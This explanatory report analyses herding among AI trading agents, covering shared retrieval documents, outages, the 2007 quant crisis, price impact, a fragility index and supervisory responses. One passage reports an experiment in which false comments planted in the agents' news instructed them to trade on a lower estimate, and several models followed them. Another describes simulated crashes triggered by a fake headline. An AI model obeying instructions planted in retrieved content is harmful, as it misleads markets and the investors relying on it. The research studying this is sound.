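Even an outage clearly traced to one provider may not isolate the effect of its model. Hosted chatbots often search for documents before they answer, so an outage deprives users of both the model and its choice of sources. Many trading agents also use retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt.

Song's 2026 experiment in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* tested the effect of shared documents on agents trading cryptocurrencies in a simulation that used past minute-by-minute prices. The agents all had the same market data and fixed risk limits, and could not communicate. Song varied the share of retrieved documents they had in common from none to all.

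The average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 when they shared no documents to 0.41 when they shared all their documents. For 100 agents, that reduces the effective number of independent traders from about 20 to 2.4. The agents' combined positions became more volatile, while their average profits did not consistently improve. A model provider's customers could therefore look very similar mainly because they use the same search tool or news service.

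The same document leads to the same trade only if the agents interpret it alike, so the increase of 0.37 does not measure the documents' effect in every setting. A researcher would have to vary both the model and the documents to separate their effects. The correlations in this table are invented to show why.

| | Different documents | Same documents |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 0.02 | 0.15 |
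| Same model | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Sharing a model adds 0.03 when the documents differ and 0.25 when they are the same, so the model has no single true effect. In this example, a regulator could make agents trade much less alike by diversifying either the models or the documents. If agents in a real market behaved this way, an outage that affected only the model would have a much larger effect on a day when they were all reading the same report.

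### What agents do during an outage

A person who can't reach ChatGPT can still read the news and place an order, but an agent with no backup may stop trading until its model is back online. Its owner's account then provides no evidence of how the agent would trade without the model, and the difference-in-differences compares a full group with only the agents still trading.

Other agents may switch to a backup model automatically. Lee reports that Qiang Cheng, who co-wrote the 2025 outage study, expects large financial institutions to cope with the loss of one AI tool because they usually use several. Xiaoxue He argues that if people switch during an outage, the study understates the effect of AI. That seems right for trading volume but may not hold for correlation. If all the agents switch to the same backup, their correlation could stay at 0.12, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that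 a shared model had no effect. A rise in correlation between those agents and the backup provider's regular users would be one sign that this had happened.

A short outage may also leave some of the agents' trading unchanged. An agent that trades once a day at the market's opening is unaffected by a failure that afternoon, and other agents may still be executing metaorders that they began before the outage. The effect of a shared model should therefore fade gradually, and it may fade very little in the roughly 100 minutes that a typical ChatGPT outage in the sample lasted.

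Some programs don't need the model once they are running. Wu studied automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain, most of which either exploit price differences between trading venues or trade just before and after other people's orders. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, and again two days later, the number of operators releasing new trading programs was about a third below normal. The number releasing programs of any kind, most of them unrelated to trading, hardly changed, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation.

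Programs already in use kept trading during outages, and the number of arbitrage trades was 99% of its usual level, plus or minus about three percentage points. These programs have to act within milliseconds, while a hosted language model takes seconds to answer, so operators seem to use AI to write the code but not to run it. Such programs are not AI trading agents under the definition used here.

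Outage tests can miss a shared model's influence on programs it has already written. If hundreds of owners ask the same model to write a trading program, it may give them similar rules, and those programs could all sell at the same time while the model is offline. An outage would leave their correlation unchanged, so detecting the model's influence would require comparing programs written with different models.

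## Judging whether same-direction trading is dangerous

Even when an outage has confirmed that a group of AI trading agents buy and sell together partly because they share a model, an analyst doesn't know whether the group can do harm. The agents could produce an order imbalance of −0.9 while either correcting an inflated price or acting on a false report, and the imbalance hardly matters if they make only 0.01% of the market's trades. The danger depends mostly on how far their trading moves prices and whether the resulting losses force them to trade more.

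### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, hedge funds that chose stocks with quantitative models lost heavily while most other investors noticed little. Many of these funds were market-neutral. They bought some stocks and shorted others (sold borrowed shares) in equal amounts, so that a rise or fall in the whole market would hardly affect them.

The funds kept their trades secret, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulated a simple market-neutral strategy. Each day it bought the stocks that had done worst the day before and shorted those that had done best.

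| Date | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 index |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The strategy lost 6.85% in three days, or about 7.6 standard deviations based on the previous year's volatility, while the index lost about 0.9%. After Friday's rebound, the strategy was down only 0.43% for the week, so its weekly return would not have looked unusual.

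Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. Its sales lowered the prices of stocks that similar funds owned, and its purchases raised the prices of stocks they had shorted. Those funds lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further. Borrowing multiplied the losses. In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) calculate that a momentum portfolio with 8:1 leverage would have lost about 31% on 8 and 9 August. A fund that cut its positions after such a loss would have missed much of Friday's recovery.

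In the second paper, Khandani and Lo used records of individual trades and found that prices had become more sensitive to trading before the crisis. They estimate that trading $5,000 of a stock on 26 July moved the price as much as trading about $353,000 had on 2 July, though that ratio depends heavily on the formula used. They also infer that some fast-trading funds, which had been acting as market makers without being obliged to, withdrew starting on 8 August. They describe their whole account as tentative because they had no records from the funds.

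A detector that added up the funds' trades across all stocks would have missed the crisis. A fund that sells $10 million of the stocks it owns and buys back $10 million of the stocks it has shorted has an imbalance of zero overall, but −1 in the first set of stocks and +1 in the second. Order flow also doesn't reveal borrowing, so a supervisor would have to ask the funds' lenders about it.

### Paying for other traders' orders

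Crowding also costs money on ordinary days. Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018), in *Co-impact*, studied 7.7 million institutional metaorders in US stocks from January 2007 to June 2010. They found that the price responds to the metaorders' net total, however many investors are behind it. On average,

price move = Y × σ × √(net volume / day's total volume)

Here σ is the stock's daily volatility and Y is a constant of about 1. The price rises if the metaorders are net purchases and falls if they are net sales.

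Suppose σ is 2% and an agent buys 0.1% of the day's volume. Alone, it would raise the price by about 0.06%. If 100 agents do the same, they buy 10% of the volume and raise the price by about 0.6%, so each faces ten times the price rise it would have caused alone. If 50 buy and 50 sell, their effects cancel.

The correlation between the directions of different managers' metaorders was only about 0.025. *Order flow and price formation* (2021), a review of this research, attributes such agreement mainly to similar strategies. Even a correlation of 0.025 is costly for investors in a large group. When one of 100 investors buys, the other 99 are on average net buyers by 99 × 0.025, or about 2.5 orders, so most of the expected pressure on the price comes from other investors' trades. Song's simulated agents reached a correlation of 0.41 when they shared all their documents. At that level, the other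 99 would be net buyers by about 41 orders.

The formula describes an average and explains little of the price move on any one day. In Bucci and colleagues' data, which covered about 5% of trading volume, it explained only 0.35% of the variation in daily price moves.

Over longer periods, the cost can be large. In *Whales or minnows?*, Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, who chairs the investment firm Capital Fund Management, roughly estimates that if investors withdrew $250 billion from value strategies over a year, the price impact alone would cost a typical leveraged, market-neutral value portfolio about 20%. But he points out that owning shares is the most crowded trade of all and has still paid off in the long run. He considers a trade crowded when the investors on one side are more likely to act together than those on the other.

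### When agreement helps prices

Agents that trade alike can also make prices more accurate. The best evidence comes from simulations in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Jillian Ross and colleagues. They first gave seven language models 64 market scenarios that varied recent price movements, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between an asset's price and its fundamental value. Any sensible trader would buy an underpriced asset, so the researchers removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, then correlated the remainder across all 21 pairs of models.

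Pairs of more capable models, as measured by general benchmarks unrelated to finance, had higher correlations. Capability and a shared provider together explained 48% or 58% of the differences in correlation between pairs, depending on the benchmark, but only capability was a significant predictor. The result for providers is weak evidence because only about three of the 21 pairs shared a provider. It also concerns different models from the same company, so it doesn't show how alike two agents running the same model would be.

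Ross and colleagues then built a market for a single asset whose value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The agents received a noisy estimate of this value. With all three models tested, the price tracked the value more closely as agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When every trader was an agent, the average gap between price and value was 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model.

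In another version, every agent also read eight comments per round falsely claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. This time, the price became less accurate as agents replaced random traders. In a market with only agents, the average gap was five to seven times what it was with only random traders. The agents had always traded in the direction that corrected the price when they read ordinary mixed commentary, but with the false comments Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 42% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 54% and a Gemini model 68%.

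The comments also told agents to trade on a lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether agents follow instructions planted in their news. Each market contained only one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of models would have done better. Still, it shows why an analyst who detects agreement should ask what information the agents share. If they all rely on one report, someone can check it. Whether the price later reverses is also informative, but the analyst learns this too late to give a warning.

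### Two effective investors

Kohli, whose estimator uses sums to measure agreement without pooling client records, also simulated what happens when many people let AI agents manage their savings. The agents follow mathematical rules and are not language models. They trade 20 large US stocks, and their trades move prices according to a version of the square-root formula. Kohli resampled the stocks' underlying returns from 1990–2022 data.

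Each agent has views about which stocks will do well. Part of a view is common to all AI providers, part is specific to the agent's provider and part is specific to its client. For a very large number of agents, the effective number of independent investors is

n = 1 / ((1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H))

where h is the share of the variation in views that is specific to the client, c is the share of the rest that is common to all providers, and H is provider concentration, the sum of the providers' squared market shares.

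Kohli sets h at 0.4, takes c = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues' experiment, and gets H = 0.66 from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the market. These values give 1 / (0.6 × 0.823), or about 2.0 effective investors. Kohli calls this a monoculture floor because the variance of average demand can't fall below a fixed level, however many agents join. Even a market split among countless tiny providers would have only 3.5 effective investors, because c would still be 0.48.

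The estimate of 2.0 for n is uncertain. It relies on chatbot usage, which is a poor guide to which models trading agents run on, and using shares of business spending on AI models instead raises n to 2.7. The choice of h matters more, since Kohli elsewhere varies it from 0.2 to 0.9, which would move n from about 1.5 to 12.

### The fragility index

Kohli measures danger by the tail loss. The agents cause the stock index to fall by more than this amount in only 1% of five-day periods. The tail loss was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Ordinary volatility barely changed, so a supervisor watching volatility would have missed the danger.

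To predict the tail loss, Kohli proposes a fragility index:

index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √s / (1 − k)

Y is a price-impact constant like the one in Bucci and colleagues' formula, and σ is the stock index's daily volatility. The variable s is the standard deviation of the agents' daily net trading, expressed as a fraction of the market's daily volume. Multiplying by 10,000 gives the result in hundredths of a percentage point.

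The loop gain, k, measures how strongly the agents' selling amplifies a fall in the market. It is the amount they sell for each 1% fall, multiplied by the further percentage fall that each unit of selling causes. If k is 0.2, a 1% fall leads to selling that lowers prices by another 0.2%, then 0.04%, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25%. If k is 0.8, the total is 5%.

With Y = 1, σ = 1%, s = 4% and k = 0.2, the index is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 25. Kohli uses a regression to convert the index into a predicted tail loss.

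Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen settings, such as the agents' market share, the number of providers and the strictness of risk rules. Each economy ran for five years. Kohli calculated each measure from the first half of the run and used it to predict the tail loss in the second half. The regression was fitted on 160 economies and tested on the other 80.

| Measure | Variation in tail losses explained |
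|---|---|
| Fragility index | 56% |
| Fragility index without the loop gain | 56% |
| Variability of agents' net trading (s) | 35% |
| Agents' share of the market | 23% |
| Correlation of agents' views | 12% |
| Correlation of agents' trades | 1% |
| Provider concentration | None |

The index's average error was 0.39 percentage points, which is large compared with a median tail loss of 0.87%. The loop gain added nothing because it stayed small in these economies, where each extra unit of selling moves the price less than the one before.

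The correlation of agents' trades explains so little partly because it leaves out how much they trade. A thousand tiny accounts in perfect agreement can't move a large stock. By Kohli's approximation, s is proportional to the agents' market share and to the square root of their correlation. Doubling their market share therefore raises the index by about 41%, while doubling their correlation raises it by only 19%. A high correlation is still evidence that agents have something in common, but an analyst judging whether they are dangerous should first estimate how much they trade.

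To calculate s and k, the analyst has to know which trades come from agents. Kohli expects investment platforms to supply those totals, so the index can't be calculated from the public trade record alone.

### Why adding providers didn't help

In the simulation, agents that share a view mostly move money between stocks. If they all prefer a chipmaker to a bank, they buy the chipmaker and sell the bank, and the index hardly moves. A shared risk rule makes them sell part of every holding. Half of Kohli's agents have a volatility target. An agent with a 10% target halves its holdings of every stock if its portfolio's volatility rises to 20%. The agents measure volatility in the same way, so many of them sell on the same day. Another rule makes 30% of the agents halve their holdings after a 15% loss.

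Kohli then changed one feature at a time and reran the same simulated markets.

| Change | Effect on tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (± 5) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% (± 4) |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (± 6) |
| Limiting agents' share of volume on heavy days | −35% (± 4) |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules | −52% (± 6) |
| The last three changes together | −63% (± 4) |

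The three changes together had no measurable cost to clients. The best remedy depended on the rule. Different settings cut the tail loss from volatility targets by 65% but had no clear effect on selling triggered by losses. Slower trading cut the tail loss from that selling by 34%.

Provider concentration did matter when only one provider's model was wrong. Kohli made the agents of a single provider wrongly pessimistic for five days. The index fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the same error reached every provider, the index fell by 1.2–1.3% however the agents were divided among providers. Ross and colleagues' false commentary also reached every provider, so adding providers might not have helped either.

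### How far to trust the simulation

One independent researcher, Kohli, built this model without data on real agents' trades and has released the code so others can check it. The model's tail-loss estimates are rough, since what appears to be the same baseline had a tail loss of 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another.

The test on 240 economies is also easier than that number suggests. Kohli varied the settings but kept the same basic mechanism, and the index uses the same square-root relationship that moves prices in the simulation. Real prices may not follow that relationship as closely, so the 56% result probably overstates how well the index would work in a real market.

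The conclusion that shared views are fairly harmless to the whole market depends on what the views are about. Kohli's agents mostly disagree with the market about which stocks to prefer, but real models may share a view of the whole market. The three models in Zhang's record seemed to, because they nearly always output Buy. Kohli's test with wrongly pessimistic agents shows that a shared view of stocks in general can lower the index.

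The agents can't short stocks either. When market-neutral funds rushed to cut their risk in August 2007, they caused one another heavy losses but barely moved the index, so a measure based on the index would not have detected the problem. Kohli also measured movements in individual stocks, and the three changes combined reduced the largest of these movements by 33%.

The simulation could be too reassuring because of its assumption about liquidity. Real market makers can leave the market, as they seem to have done in 2007. When Kohli let trading conditions worsen more sharply under stress, the price distortions grew without limit in one of three economies. The same economies remained stable with the three changes in place.

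The advice to vary risk rules is more believable than any of the percentages. If agents sell at different thresholds, the same small fall can't trigger them all, regardless of exactly how trading affects prices. The three changes also reduced the tail loss by 59–70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

### Most alarms would be false

Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms if dangerous days are rare. Suppose 1% of days are dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of them but also sounds on 5% of safe days. These rates are invented. Out of 10,000 days:

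| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous days | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 safe days | 495 | 9,405 |

Of the 585 alarms, 90 are real, or about 15%. In a year of 250 trading days, a supervisor would get about 15 alarms, of which two or three would be real. An alarm still raises the chance of danger from 1% to 15%, which justifies a closer look but not a halt in trading.

Catching every dangerous day would raise the share of true alarms only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise that share to 48%. Another option is to act only when two detectors sound together. If both had the original error rates and made their mistakes independently, 77% of joint alarms would be true, though the pair would catch only 81% of dangerous days. Two detectors based on order flow would probably both sound on the same busy news days, so the second should use different information,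 such as how much the agents have borrowed.

As with comparing accounts in pairs, testing every stock separately would multiply the false alarms.

Nobody can yet measure these rates for AI agents. At 2.5 dangerous days a year, ten years of data would contain only 25, so an estimated detection rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

### What to do about a reading

The response should cost less when the evidence is weaker. A reasonable scale would be:

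| Evidence | Supervisor | Exchange | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high reading | Check for news, index changes and common owners | Keep the full order records | Look for copied or faulty accounts |
| Repeated readings from a group large enough to move prices | Ask about borrowing, risk rules and shared information | Test how the market would cope without the group's passive orders | Vary default stop-loss levels and spread out large trades |
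| Falling prices trigger more selling while liquidity shrinks | Coordinate brokers, exchanges and model providers | Use existing trading pauses | Limit the rate of new orders and close positions gradually |

At the first level, restricting trading would probably do more harm than good. If the agents are correcting a price, as they did in Ross and colleagues' first market, stopping them would keep the price wrong. If they are reacting to a false report, a prompt public correction is easy to issue and might be enough.

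Most of the useful work should happen at the second level, while markets are calm. The broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026 (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*). If many of those accounts used the same default stop-loss, Robinhood could vary the default across accounts without knowing which model each one runs on. A broker worried about borrowing should also raise its collateral requirements at this stage, because raising them during a fall could force the sales it wants to prevent.

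At the third level, existing safeguards may not be enough. Wang and Saxena measured how three language models responded to a fake headline, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that behaved the same way. With 400 agents, one headline caused a crash in every run. The pause that US exchanges apply to individual stocks didn't start in any of the 300 headline runs. Automatic halts and hard loss limits that operate outside the language model prevented the crashes. But if a loss limit works by selling, its threshold should differ between accounts, or it could cause the simultaneous selling that Kohli found.

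The kind of kill switch Breeden has raised carries a similar risk. Stopping agents that are selling would reduce the downward pressure on prices, but cancelling all their orders would also remove any bids they have waiting. If agents supply much of a stock's liquidity, the next seller could then push the price down further. A safer switch would block new aggressive sales first and leave the agents' existing bids in the order book.
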